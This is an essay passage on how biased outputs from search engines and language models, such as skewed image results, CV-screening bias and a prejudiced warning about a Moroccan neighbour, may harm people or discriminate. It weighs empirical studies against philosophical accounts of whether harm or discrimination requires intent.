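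Three days is short, but people search for pictures repeatedly, so small effects could add up. Kay and colleagues' equation gives a rough range. If every exposure worked like the first and each new estimate became the starting point for the next, people who always saw women would eventually give estimates about 36 points higher than people who always saw men. If each effect instead wore off before the next search, the difference would never exceed 7 points. For the actual shortfall of women in Google's pictures in 2013, the corresponding figures are just under 2 points and a third of a point.

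The equation was not designed for this, and its experiment exposed participants only once. Kay and colleagues appeal to cultivation theory, the idea from television research that what viewers see over the years shapes their view of reality. The theory may also apply to search engines, but people who see skewed images also meet real nurses and engineers, who may correct the impression. None of these experiments tested whether participants later hired, befriended or avoided people differently in their ordinary lives.

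### Decisions about job applicants

In hiring, an association can affect people without changing anyone's beliefs, because employers may let a program sort applications. The usual test is to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Economists developed it to study human employers. In the best-known American experiment, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. Replacing a prejudiced recruiter with a biased program may therefore do no additional harm, although one program can screen applicants for many employers at once.

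In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan studied software that ranks CVs by comparing their embeddings with a job description. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace uses of language models, white-associated names came out ahead in 85% of cases, and Black men's names never came out ahead of white men's. These figures show how often one set of names came out ahead, but not by how much. A tiny difference in similarity could produce the same percentage, but it would still matter if a recruiter read only the first page of a long ranking.

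For a 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, half under women's names and half under men's. ChatGPT wrote them in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o mini. The women it invented were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The researchers then had ChatGPT score the CVs from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, but men's rose by an extra 0.04 points for each year of age, an advantage of 1.2 points over 30 years.

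Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men, so the result can't be summarised as a bias against women. The scores are also weak evidence of how ChatGPT would treat real applicants, because it was scoring CVs it had written itself. It had given the men more experience, so some of their advantage may have come from the CVs' contents rather than their sex. The first half of the test is more worrying for ordinary users, because a woman who asked for a draft CV without giving her age could get one that made her look like a beginner.

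*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with pairs of CVs, using 24,024 paired job postings for each model, a scale comparable to the large field experiments with human employers. The direction of the racial bias reversed between older and newer generations of models. A finding about one generation is therefore a poor guide to the next, which may disadvantage a different group. An average over all 14 models could also hide the problem, because opposite biases cancel out in the average even though each applicant is still exposed to the bias of the model the employer uses.

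The models in this audit ran at a temperature of zero, so a slight preference could decide every close case, as in the nurse example. The audit shows what the models would decide, but not what happened to actual applicants. The class action over Workday's screening software, which a federal judge in California allowed to proceed in June 2026, may provide that evidence.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

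Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, but this protects applicants only if that person is willing to disagree with the program. In 2025, Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated language model whose racial preferences the researchers had set. *BiasLab* reports that people without recommendations chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, while people given biased recommendations followed them up to 90% of the time. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), people followed the recommendations even when the model was only moderately biased.

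Suppose a program recommends the white candidate in 60 of 100 evenly matched pairs, and a recruiter follows 90% of its recommendations regardless of the candidate's race. The recruiter will choose the white candidate 54 times on the program's advice and 4 times against it, or 58 times in all. An even split would be 50, so human review reduces the excess only from 10 to 8.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* reports that participants copied the preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly, but resisted when the bias was extreme and obvious. One would expect this if they were not prejudiced themselves and simply failed to notice the moderate bias. A recruiter who sees three recommendations has little chance of detecting a pattern that shows up only over hundreds. If the candidates seemed about equally good, following the system was also a sensible way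 to choose between them.

The 90% figure is a maximum, not an average, and the participants were not risking a bad hire in their own company. Because the researchers invented the model's bias, the experiment measures how readily people go along with a bias, not how biased real systems are. The audits of CV screening measure bias in the programs but involve no recruiters. Together, the experiment and the audits make it likely that people have missed out on jobs because of biased programs, but neither can identify a particular person who did.

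### Injury to the person described

A description can also harm the person it describes, regardless of how other people act on it. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine a program that rates someone as a credit risk but still approves the loan. A study of lending would record no loss to the applicant. But if the rating is wrong and the applicant learns of it, they may think less of themselves.

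The effects Chien and Danks describe include stress, social anxiety and a narrower sense of what one could do in life. They cite studies in which girls who believed they were worse at football played worse, and others that link racial stereotypes to distress and neglect of one's own basic needs. These studies concern stereotypes in general, not the output of language models, so they make it plausible that a chatbot could harm people in this way but don't show how often it does. Chien and Danks propose measuring this with established psychological questionnaires, though they acknowledge that users would soon tire of answering a survey after every conversation.

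They also warn against looking only at averages. A slight reluctance to apply for a job might be too small to matter for any one person, yet reduce the number of women who apply across a profession. One person might also give up a career because of something a program wrote, and the figures for the group would hardly change.

### Is a demeaning output a harm in itself?

Researchers disagree about whether effects of this kind are what makes a demeaning output harmful. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied programs that label photographs. In their view, such a program does representational harm when it helps to reproduce a social hierarchy, by casting some groups as inferior to others. The harm is to the standing of the whole group and not to specific individuals. They distinguish four ways of doing it:

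- treating the boundaries of a group as natural and fixed, as a program does if it reads people's gender from their faces;
- stereotyping, as when a program labels female doctors as nurses;
- demeaning, as when Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas";
- erasing, as when a program fails to label someone in a hijab as a person.

On this account, even accurate labels can do harm. If a program describes men by their professions and women by their looks, every label may be correct, but together they will still suggest that looks are what matters about women.

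Chien and Danks object that definitions like these describe signs of harm rather than the harm itself. They locate the harm in changes to people's beliefs, feelings and judgements, which may go on to hurt someone. They also think earlier researchers too often assumed that an unflattering output makes inequality worse, without showing how. Some unflattering associations may be useful. If less educated people do have more trouble repaying loans, a lender that hides this fact may give them loans without the support they need.

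Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to resolve the disagreement using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the words someone says, the act performed in saying them and the effect. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request and the effect is that the salt arrives. Corvi and colleagues argue that stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, while the harm is an effect. On this view, Katzman and colleagues were mainly classifying what systems do, and Chien and Danks were mainly classifying what happens to people afterwards. That removes some of the dispute, but Corvi and colleagues also hold that an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, before it has changed anyone's beliefs, which brings the dispute back.

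Researchers' accounts of harm differ on whether an output can do harm if nobody reads it. Suppose a company tests a language model overnight, the model writes that Roma people are thieves, and an automatic process deletes the sentence before morning. Chien and Danks's account implies that this does no harm because no one's mind has changed, while Corvi and colleagues' account implies that the harm occurs when the model generates the sentence. Katzman and colleagues' position is less clear. They define the harm only in terms of reproducing a hierarchy, but they explain that labels matter because people read them and learn whom to regard as important, and this reason does not apply to a deleted sentence that nobody read.

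Chien and Danks have the better answer here. Corvi and colleagues define entrenchment as further cementing a hierarchy in the world, and the deleted sentence does not seem to have done that. It did not make Roma people poorer, less safe or less respected. It is evidence that the model would insult them in front of a reader, but that is a risk of harm, which the company can still prevent.

A racist or sexist sentence produced by an algorithm may be objectionable even if nobody ever sees it, but that is different from saying it does harm. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, argue that research on algorithms often confuses harms with wrongs. A company might wrong a group without harming it by building a machine that produces insults nobody sees, just as a clerk might wrong a stranger by secretly reading their letters. Calling this a harm would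 make it harder to tell which outputs have hurt people.

The view that harm requires a change of mind has its own difficulty with outputs that preserve existing beliefs. The mostly male pictures of perukers changed hardly any beliefs, but they preserved an assumption that balanced pictures would have overturned. A group's low standing may depend on thousands of small confirmations like this, none of which produces a measurable change. Chien and Danks could account for such cases by comparing people's beliefs with what they would have believed had the output been different, instead of with what they believed before. Katzman and colleagues' concern for the standing of groups would then still apply, but researchers would have to demonstrate the effects on that standing.

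A model's output can also have an effect when nobody reads it. If a model generates a note that an applicant is probably unreliable and another program rejects her because of it, she loses a chance at the job even though no person saw the note. Both sides can agree that she has been harmed.

### Back into the training data

An output can also do harm later, if a company trains another model on it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes a "vicious loop" in which biased output influences people's decisions, and the results of those decisions end up in the text and feedback used to train the next model. The paper argues that biases therefore compound from one generation of models to the next, but does not measure this.

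Some evidence supports separate parts of the loop. When Kay and colleagues asked people to pick a picture of a worker for a business presentation, people tended to pick one whose sex matched the stereotype of the job. If such presentations go online, search engines will find more of the same pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the local languages of 37 countries, and later of 52, and found a higher proportion of men in the results for countries with greater gender inequality. The correlation was about 0.5 both times. This fits a loop, but the same correlation would appear if societies shaped the pictures without being influenced by them.

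Even a complete loop need not make bias grow without limit. Suppose human writing gives every model a bias of b, and each model passes a fraction g of its own bias on to the next. The bias then settles at

b / (1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. If g is 0.1, the loop adds about 11% to the original bias, which would be hard to detect. If g is 0.9, the bias ends up ten times as large, and if g is 1 or more, it never stops growing. The value of g depends on how much of the training text comes from models or from people they have influenced, and on how strongly each step carries the bias forward. The small effects in Kay and colleagues' experiment suggest that some steps are weak, while the readiness of people to follow hiring recommendations suggests that others are strong.

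Other influences can also outweigh the loop. The three authors themselves note that people have become less biased over the centuries, although every generation learned from the books and pictures of the one before. Developers can change the direction of bias faster than that. The racial bias in the 2026 audit reversed, whereas it would have grown if each generation of models had simply copied and strengthened the hiring bias of the last.

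## Does harm or discrimination require intent?

The 2025 hiring experiment with a deliberately biased model is informative about real models only if a candidate loses the same job whether somebody programmed the preference or a model learned it from data. Behind that assumption is a simple argument:

1. People suffer harm when something sets back their interests, for example in health, income, reputation or peace of mind.
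2. Whether something sets back a person's interests depends on what happens to that person, not on anyone else's state of mind.
3. People can therefore suffer harm that nobody intended.

The conclusion is only about harm. It leaves open whether an output that nobody intended can also discriminate against people or wrong them.

### The same warning with two histories

Suppose that Karim, a Moroccan man, moves into a block of flats, and his neighbour Anna types "my new neighbour is Moroccan" into a search assistant. She gets a warning to keep her door locked and the police number ready. If she had typed "Spanish", she would have got a suggestion to take him a bottle of wine. Anna would see the same warning whether an engineer who despises Moroccans had secretly added a rule to produce it or the model had learned the association from its training text without anyone at the company knowing.

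If she then avoids Karim, or tells the landlord that he worries her, he is equally badly off either way. The main philosophical accounts of harm support this. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word, though neither has a state of mind. He thought the usual legal sense was narrower, covering only interests that human beings "invade", alone or in groups and organisations. In that sense, somebody must have done something, but they need not have intended the result. The learned warning could meet even this definition, since a company chose to release the assistant.

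Rabenberg's *Harm* sets out three accounts of harm. The first compares a person's position with what it would otherwise have been, and Feinberg defended an influential version of it. The second compares the person's position with what it was before. The third, from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, makes no comparison. It counts a condition as harmful if it clashes severely enough with the will of the person in it, so only the victim's will matters.

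These accounts can differ on whether Karim has suffered harm, for example if the warning only confirmed what Anna already thought. But each account implies the same answer in both versions, because none of them refers to the engineer's motives.

Malice is not enough for harm either. Suppose the model had also learned the association, so that it would have produced the warning without the engineer's rule. If we simply compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, the engineer has left Karim no worse off, even though he intended harm. Many people find that hard to accept, and cases with two sufficient causes are a well-known difficulty for this kind of comparison. But the usual remedies rely on a better theory of causes, not on the engineer's motives.

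Intent can still affect how much something hurts. Karim would probably be more upset to learn that an engineer had targeted Moroccans than that a model had absorbed an old prejudice. But this extra distress comes from what he believes about the cause. He would feel just as bad if a newspaper wrongly blamed a malicious engineer for the learned warning, and he would feel no worse than in the learned version if nobody ever discovered the engineer's rule.

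### Can an insult be an accident?

The second premise is least convincing when the injury is an insult. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". He was explaining why early law, which grew out of vengeance, dealt mainly with intentional injuries. A kick and a stumble may leave the same bruise, but the kick seems to add a further injury that depends on what the kicker had in mind. If so, Karim suffers an injury in the written-in version that he does not suffer in the learned one, even if he never finds out.

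Intent matters partly because it helps predict further harm. Someone who kicks a dog is likely to do it again, while someone who stumbles over it will probably be more careful. This reasoning applies poorly to software, because a model that has learned a racist or sexist association can repeat it, without any intent, to everyone who types a similar phrase until somebody notices.

In 1978 the law professor Larry Simon argued that nobody can settle whether one person insulted another without assessing the speaker's attitudes or goals. A friend's criticism may hurt, but you will not feel insulted if you believe the friend is trying to help you get on better with people. The same words from an enemy might well be an insult. People also say "no insult intended" as an excuse, which would be odd if intentions were irrelevant.

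Simon was right about how people use the word "insult", but his example shows that the listener decides whether to feel insulted by judging the context, and can judge it wrongly. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, finds the same point in Holmes's remark. Holmes would have had no reason to mention that a dog can tell a kick from a stumble unless it mattered how the recipient was likely to interpret the act.

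The law professor Charles Lawrence replies to Simon in *The Id, the Ego, and Equal Protection* (1987). He imagines a well-meaning white employer who notices that her Black employees usually sit together at lunch and builds them a separate dining room. She wants to make them comfortable, but the room stigmatises them because of what separate facilities for Black people have meant in America. Conversely, an intended insult that everyone takes as harmless causes no stigma. Lawrence has the better argument about stigma, because stigma consists in what other people think of a group. The warning lowers Karim's standing by putting an idea into Anna's head, and that idea is the same whether or not the engineer acted out of hatred.

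The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes argue more generally, in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), that an action can express an attitude that nobody feels. Musicians can play sad music without being sad. Lawmakers who take the vote away from Black people express contempt for them, even if the lawmakers feel none and only want to please white voters. What an action expresses depends on how people can reasonably interpret it in light of history and shared conventions. Teenagers who sound a car horn late at night to call a friend express a lack of consideration for the neighbours, although they never thought about the neighbours.

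Anderson and Pildes say that a person suffers "expressive harm" when someone treats her according to principles that express the wrong attitude towards her. If your neighbours casually throw beer bottles onto your lawn, you have to put up with their rudeness as well as clear up the mess, whereas you would have only the mess to deal with if a strong wind had knocked over their bin and blown the bottles across.

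The learned warning could be more like the thrown bottles or the windblown ones. The example of the sad music suggests that the warning's history is irrelevant, since anyone can recognise the contempt in the words. But the bottles also look the same however they arrived, so expressive harm must also depend on what somebody did. Nobody at the company wrote the learned warning, but people there decided to give the public machine-written advice about strangers, and decided how much to check it first. If they tested answers about medicines thoroughly and never thought about nationalities, they resemble the careless neighbours. Anderson and Pildes explicitly include negligent, inconsiderate and reckless conduct. If the company took every reasonable precaution, the warning is closer to the windblown bottles.

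Expressive harm therefore requires conduct that expresses something, but it does not require intent. It also differs from harm as the simple argument uses the term. Anderson and Pildes locate expressive harm in the principle that someone acts on and treat the effects separately, so a person can suffer it without ending up worse off, which makes it closer to a wrong. The objection does not refute the second premise, because the harmful effects of an insult depend on how people understand it, and whatever else is bad about an insult does not set back anyone's interests.

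This reply would fail if people had an interest in not being held in contempt, even contempt they never discover, as some philosophers have proposed. But it is hard to explain why secret contempt makes its target's life worse, rather than just being a fault in the person who feels it. If the explanation is that the contempt is wrong, then calling it a harm adds nothing to calling it wrong.

### Has anyone discriminated?

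The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a 2026 survey of the field, starts with a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. This definition leaves open whether the discrimination is wrong, and it can cover both versions of the warning, depending on what "because" means.

On one reading, the trait has to be among somebody's reasons for acting. The engineer who writes in the warning then discriminates against Karim, but nobody does if the system learns it. This reading has trouble with unconscious bias, because a manager who marks women down without noticing seems to discriminate against them even though their sex is not one of the manager's reasons. On the other reading, the trait only has to explain the disadvantage. The usual test is to change only the trait and see whether the disadvantage disappears. Charente Libre's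 testers applied this test when they replaced "Moroccan" with "Spaniard", and the learned warning fails it as clearly as the written-in one.

Hellman gives a version of the paired case with human employers. Employer A deliberately prefers white candidates when applicants are equally qualified. Employer B means to hire the best candidate, but slightly undervalues the achievements of non-white candidates without realising it. The bias is so small that B hires the same people as A. Hellman argues that race was a factor in both employers' decisions, even though B was unaware of it. Orchestras audition musicians behind a screen because even a fair-minded director can be biased without realising it.

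The explanatory reading may count too much as discrimination. Benjamin Eidelson, a theorist of discrimination, gives the example of a state that doesn't increase its funding for middle schools. Marginalised pupils would suffer most, so on this reading their group membership helps to explain their disadvantage, but it seems wrong to say that the state has discriminated against them. This objection has some force against calling every unequal effect of an algorithm discriminatory, but less against calling the learned warning discriminatory. The word "Moroccan" changed the answer, whereas the state would make the same funding decision whoever the pupils were.

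Direct discrimination can be unintentional and indirect discrimination can be intentional, according to the encyclopedia, though people often assume otherwise. Employer B discriminates directly because he responds to the candidates' race, but he does not intend to discriminate. An employer who dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches in order to get rid of women discriminates indirectly but on purpose.

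### If the wrong is in someone's mind

Calling the warning discriminatory does not show that it wrongs Karim. *Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) gives three main explanations of why discrimination is wrong: harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. Intent matters most in theories that emphasise the agent's attitude, though not all of these require it.

Jorge Garcia's essay *The Heart of Racism* (1996) treats racism as a form of ill will. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his view that racism begins in people's hearts and spreads to the actions and institutions it "infects". On this view, an institution with no connection to racial ill will is not racist, even if it leaves a racial group worse off. The engineer's warning would therefore be plainly racist, while the learned warning seems not to be.

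Two details of Garcia's theory complicate this. He counts "hard-hearted racist indifference" to foreseeable bad effects as racism, as well as the intention to harm. A company that foresaw warnings about Moroccans and did not care because those affected were only Moroccans would satisfy his definition without intending harm. His metaphor of infection also raises the question of whether ill will can pass from the people who wrote the training text to the model. Some of them presumably did hate Moroccans. If their hatred can infect a model, it makes the learned warning racist, though nobody at the company shares that hatred. Garcia was writing about human institutions, so his theory does not settle whether a model can be infected this way.

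Critics object that people can help keep a racial group down without hating anyone, by following customs or believing what they grew up with. The theory is more convincing as an account of what makes a person racist than of everything that can be wrong with an action. It explains why many people hesitate to call a machine racist, but a warning can wrong Karim without being racist.

According to the encyclopedia's summary of his 1992 article, the legal theorist Larry Alexander originally held that discrimination is wrong when someone acts on a particular bias, the false judgement that members of a group have less moral worth than others. The engineer probably does this. In the learned version, nobody at the company judges Moroccans to be worth less, so under Alexander's theory the warning isn't intrinsically wrong. It might still be wrong for a different reason, such as its effects.

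Lippert-Rasmussen has a counterexample to theories of this kind, which assumes for the sake of argument that animals have the same moral status as people. One scientist performs painful experiments on animals in the false belief that they matter less. Another performs the same experiments knowing that the animals matter equally. The second scientist hardly seems more respectful, so the false belief cannot be what makes the experiments disrespectful. Likewise, an engineer who accepted that Moroccans were his equals, and wrote the warning to amuse his friends, would treat Karim no better.

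Eidelson (2015) proposes a form of disrespect that avoids this problem. Respecting people as equals requires trying to find out their interests, counting those interests as reasons, and giving them the same weight as anyone else's. Both scientists fail to do this, as does the engineer, who treats Karim's nationality as a reason to discount his interests. Hostility can make disrespect worse, but someone can also show disrespect by failing to take people into account.

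Under Eidelson's theory, whether the company disrespected Karim by releasing the learned version depends on how it made its decisions. Suppose it tested thousands of answers about Americans and Germans but none about Moroccans, because it did not expect complaints from them. It would have given Karim's interests less weight, although nobody wished him ill. If it tested for every nationality with equal care and missed this warning through bad luck, it did not disrespect him. Two companies could therefore release the same model and only one would wrong Karim. The philosopher Sophia Moreau similarly explains the wrong of unintended discrimination as negligence, a failure to treat other people's interests as equal in importance to one's own.

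### If the wrong is in the treatment

Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, by expressing that they are not the moral equals of others, and when whoever does it has power over them. What an act expresses depends on history and context, so applying this test does not require examining the company's deliberations. Dismissing someone because of the number of syllables in her surname would be arbitrary, but it would not mark her as inferior. By this standard, Google's warning about a person from Virginia Beach in August 2026 was silly, while the identical warning about an Algerian was demeaning. The warning about Karim demeans him equally whether it was written in or learned, because the words, the readers and the company are the same.

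The encyclopedia describes a difficulty for this theory, using the example of a tourist who repeats a word without knowing that it is a slur in the local language. If nobody is hurt and the tourist could not have known, it is hard to see what is wrong with saying it. If somebody is hurt, or the tourist should have known, the harm or the carelessness seems to explain the wrong without any appeal to the word's public meaning. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that public meaning can cause a harm of its own, because a demeaning act changes the relation between the two people and deprives one of them of recognition as someone of value.

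The objection does show that meaning matters morally only if it reaches someone or comes from someone. This undermines the claim that a demeaning sentence, such as the deleted insult about Roma people, is wrong in itself. But it does little to excuse the learned warning, because Anna has read it and a company that sells a search assistant is much better placed than a tourist to find out what its product shows people.

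Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off. Much of the harm builds up over many acts that each add a little to a group's disadvantage. The two warnings do the same harm, so on this account they are equally wrong. One objection is that a single person's contribution may be too small to make any difference. That is plausible for one prejudiced landlord, but less so for a company whose model gives similar answers to millions of people.

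The harder objection concerns discrimination that harms nobody. In the encyclopedia's example, a man fires a woman because he dislikes women, but she never learns why and soon finds a better-paid job. He still seems to have done something wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the man has a bad character, though his act was permissible. Others argue that a rule against all discrimination prevents more harm than letting people decide for themselves which cases are harmless.

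Applying this example to the warning helps explain why intent seems so important. Suppose that Anna laughs at the answer, Karim never hears of it and nobody else sees it. The engineer still seems to have done something wrong, but much less seems wrong in the learned version, especially if the company was careful. When there is no harm, there is little to object to except the agent's attitude. But an act can be wrong for one reason when it does harm and for another when it does not, so such cases do not show that the attitude is the real wrong even when there is harm.

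Moreau's theory allows for several reasons of this kind. One is the loss of what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to live, whom to meet or how to present oneself without constantly having to treat some trait as a drawback. If Karim knows that search assistants warn people about Moroccans, he may think twice before knocking on Anna's door to borrow a ladder, which a Spanish neighbour would do without hesitation. Karim loses this freedom however the warning got into the system, because other people's assumptions about Moroccans are what limit him.

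One odd answer would hardly restrict anyone's freedom. A man from Virginia Beach who heard about the warning would probably find it funny, since employers, landlords and police officers do not treat his home town as a threat. Moreau's critics argue from such contrasts that the loss of freedom depends on a group's low standing in society, which is another of the wrongs on her list. The third wrong, which like the other two does not require intent, is denying people goods they need to take part in society as equals. It would apply if the same association led a letting agent's software to reject Karim.

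The theories therefore disagree less about the learned warning than the word "intent" suggests. Garcia and Alexander, who come closest to requiring intent, explain well what is wrong with the engineer. On Eidelson's theory, a company can also do wrong by being careless about some people and careful about others. On the theories of Hellman, Lippert-Rasmussen and Moreau, Karim can have a complaint even if the company was careful, though the tourist example suggests this complaint is weaker when it rests on meaning alone.

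### Perpetrators and victims

People disagree about whether discrimination requires intent partly because they start from different perspectives. In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination through Antidiscrimination Law*, Freeman (1978) contrasted two. From the perpetrator's perspective, racial discrimination consists of actions that particular people inflict on others. From the victim's perspective, it consists of the conditions in which members of an underclass live, such as the lack of jobs, money and housing, and the experience of "being forever perceived as a member of a group".

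The two perspectives call for different remedies. From the perpetrator's perspective, discrimination is a set of bad actions, so the remedy is to identify the guilty, stop them and undo what they did. The other perspective treats discrimination as a condition, which lasts until the condition itself changes. In the written-in version, the company can dismiss the engineer and delete his rule, which solves the problem from the perpetrator's perspective. In the learned version there may be nobody to dismiss, so from the same perspective the warning is an unfortunate accident. Karim's situation is the same in both versions, as is that of other Moroccans who have trouble renting flats for reasons unrelated to either warning.

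Freeman argued that American law had adopted the perpetrator's perspective through its ideas of fault and causation. The idea of fault separates a few blameworthy people from everybody else, creating a class of "innocents" who feel no responsibility for conditions and resent being asked to help change them. The requirement of causation excludes conditions that nobody can trace to a particular wrongdoer. A company that describes a racist output as something the model "picked up from the internet" is claiming to be one of these innocents. The company may be blameless, but by Freeman's argument that does not change the condition.

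His contrast shows what the search for culprits leaves out, but it is less useful for deciding what any one company must do. If discrimination means all the conditions of living in an underclass, no search company can end it, and almost any product that reflects existing inequality contributes to it. A company can stop its assistant from warning people about Moroccans, but it needs some account of its own conduct to know where its duties end. The perpetrator's perspective has faults, but it at least assigns duties to someone who can carry them out.

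Lawrence also questions whether discrimination must be either intended or accidental. He begins by recalling 1948, when he was the only Black child in a New York kindergarten class. His teacher read out *Little Black Sambo*, a picture book whose Black hero was drawn as a minstrel-show caricature, and the other children laughed. Lawrence felt panic and shame, but he was certain even then that the teacher was a kind person who meant no harm. At college, white friends told him as a compliment that they did not think of him as a Negro. They had not noticed that the compliment implied that being a Negro was worse.

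Lawrence calls the division between intentional and unintentional discrimination a "false dichotomy". People like the teacher do not consciously seek a racist result, but the result isn't random either, because beliefs they have absorbed from their culture influence what they do. Lawrence gives two explanations. The first, from Freud, is that people push racist ideas out of consciousness because they feel guilty about them. The second, from cognitive psychology, is that children learn stereotypes from what they see around them, without anyone stating them, and later take them for facts.

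The Freudian explanation would be far-fetched for a language model, since we don't need to suppose that it feels guilt. The cognitive explanation resembles training, in which a model learns associations from examples that nobody chose to teach prejudice. In the learned version, the warning is unintended, but like the teacher's choice of book, it isn't random. It follows a pattern in what people have written about Moroccans.

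Lawrence also proposed that judges recognise such cases by asking whether a significant part of the population thinks of an action in racial terms, which doesn't require knowing what the decision-maker was thinking. He discusses a barrier that Memphis put up between a white neighbourhood and a Black one. He argues that if residents heard the story without being told the race of the drivers it kept out, nearly all of them would guess it. The same test would be easy to run on chatbots. An experimenter could remove the nationality from an answer that tells users not to share their bank details with a man they are alone with, and ask readers which nationality they think it was about. If most of them said Nigerian, the answer would have a public meaning whether or not its designers intended it.

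Lawrence also used this test to infer from an action's public meaning that unconscious attitudes had influenced the officials responsible, because they belonged to the same culture as everyone else. This inference is weaker for software. Engineers belong to that culture too, but in the learned version they did not write the warning, and it may contain prejudices that are common in the training text but rare among engineers. The test then shows what the warning means to readers but little about the engineers. Lawrence observes that a theory concerned only with stigma could do without the inference, and intent would then be irrelevant.

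### Judging the act and judging the agent

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that people care about intent, even though so much can go wrong without it, because they are often judging the agent rather than whether the act was permissible. Permissibility usually depends on the facts that count for and against an act, while the agent's reasons affect what we should think of the agent. Someone who saves a drowning man only for the reward has done the right thing, though we may not admire him for it.

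The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson makes a similar argument with an example that Hellman retells. A doctor hates a patient who is in great pain and decides to kill him with a large dose of a painkiller. But the doctor is mistaken about the drug, and the dose will relieve the pain without doing any damage. The doctor is wicked, but he ought to give the patient the drug, as any other doctor should. Similarly, suppose an engineer adds a phrase in Moroccan Arabic that he believes is obscene but that is actually a polite welcome. He has acted spitefully, but the company has no reason to remove the phrase.

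The warning about Karim is the opposite case. Anna's message gave no sign of danger, the advice treats a man as a threat because of his nationality, and the warning may make him lose his neighbours' goodwill. These reasons against showing the warning apply equally in the learned version, so the assistant should not show it in either. The engineer's malice makes him far more blameworthy than anyone in the learned version, where there may be nobody to blame, but excusing the people involved does not justify the output.

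According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon treats wrongful discrimination as an exception to his principle, in which an agent's reasons can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. A company may permissibly drop Moroccan Arabic from its voice assistant because too few customers use it. But if an engineer with the power to decide drops it because he despises its speakers, he seems to have acted impermissibly, even though they lose the same feature. The encyclopedia reports that Alexander, by contrast, later came to think that Scanlon's principle defeats the idea that disrespect makes discrimination impermissible.

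Hellman tries to do without the exception. She would say that the engineer acted wrongly because the customers' nationality affected a decision it should not have affected, which could also have happened without his knowledge. Her answer works well for employer B. It is less successful at separating the act from the agent when nationality affected the decision only through the engineer's contempt, because nobody could describe what went wrong without mentioning his state of mind. Reasons do seem to matter when a company may choose either way and only a bad reason could make the choice wrong. The warning is different because its fault is in its message to Anna, and no good motive would make it acceptable.

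Hellman also considers what someone should do after discovering an unintended effect. In one example, a law school gives preference to local applicants because this raises its students' performance, and later learns that the policy works by reducing the number of minority students. The administrator deciding whether to keep the policy has to ask whether better performance is a good enough reason for a policy that works this way. Knowing what the school originally intended would not help her decide.

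A company that discovers the learned warning is in her position. It may not be to blame for what Anna has already read, but that gives it no reason to show the same words to the next person. If it leaves the warning in place, it does so knowingly, as Google did when it kept Jew Watch in its results after the 2004 complaints.

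## Can a design be discriminatory if nobody meant it to be?

An engineer who writes a warning about Moroccans into a search assistant has designed it to discriminate. If the assistant learned the same warning from its training text, it is less obvious that anyone designed the warning, but the company still made many decisions about how to build and test the assistant. Some critics would call the result a discriminatory design, meaning one whose features or built-in choices disadvantage a group, whether or not the designers meant it. Others think this stretches the word "design" to cover everything. People had the same argument about roads and buildings long before software.

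### The low bridges of Long Island

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that physical things can settle political questions. His best-known example was about 200 low bridges on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, the official behind many of New York's roads and parks, put them over the parkways that took drivers to places such as Jones Beach. According to Winner, Moses made the bridges too low for buses in order to keep out poor and Black people, who often had no car. If so, the bridges would go on excluding people after his death without anyone having to enforce it.

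The story comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) found that Caro relied on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who measured a bridge with a yardstick decades later. Joerges also suggests that the bridges were low because American parkways generally banned buses and lorries, so Moses had no reason to pay for higher ones. People without cars could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes, although Moses had blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach.

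Letters from 1946 that City Journal found in the archives support this explanation. Moses refused to let airport buses use one of his parkways, and his staff even complained about Army trucks. But he wrote these letters nearly two decades after the first stretch of the road to Jones Beach opened, and his dislike of buses and trucks doesn't rule out prejudice against poor people.

In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) relays his finding that Moses's bridges had an average clearance of 2.73 metres, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres elsewhere. Campanella accepts that the ban on commercial traffic "had nothing to do with racial discrimination", according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. The ban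 explains why the bridges were low, but not why they were more than a foot lower than comparable ones. Caro's engineer said Moses knew that a later government could repeal a ban but could not easily raise a bridge. This would explain the difference, but it depends on one man's memory. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) still described the anecdote as "subject to debate".

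### What is left if the story is wrong?

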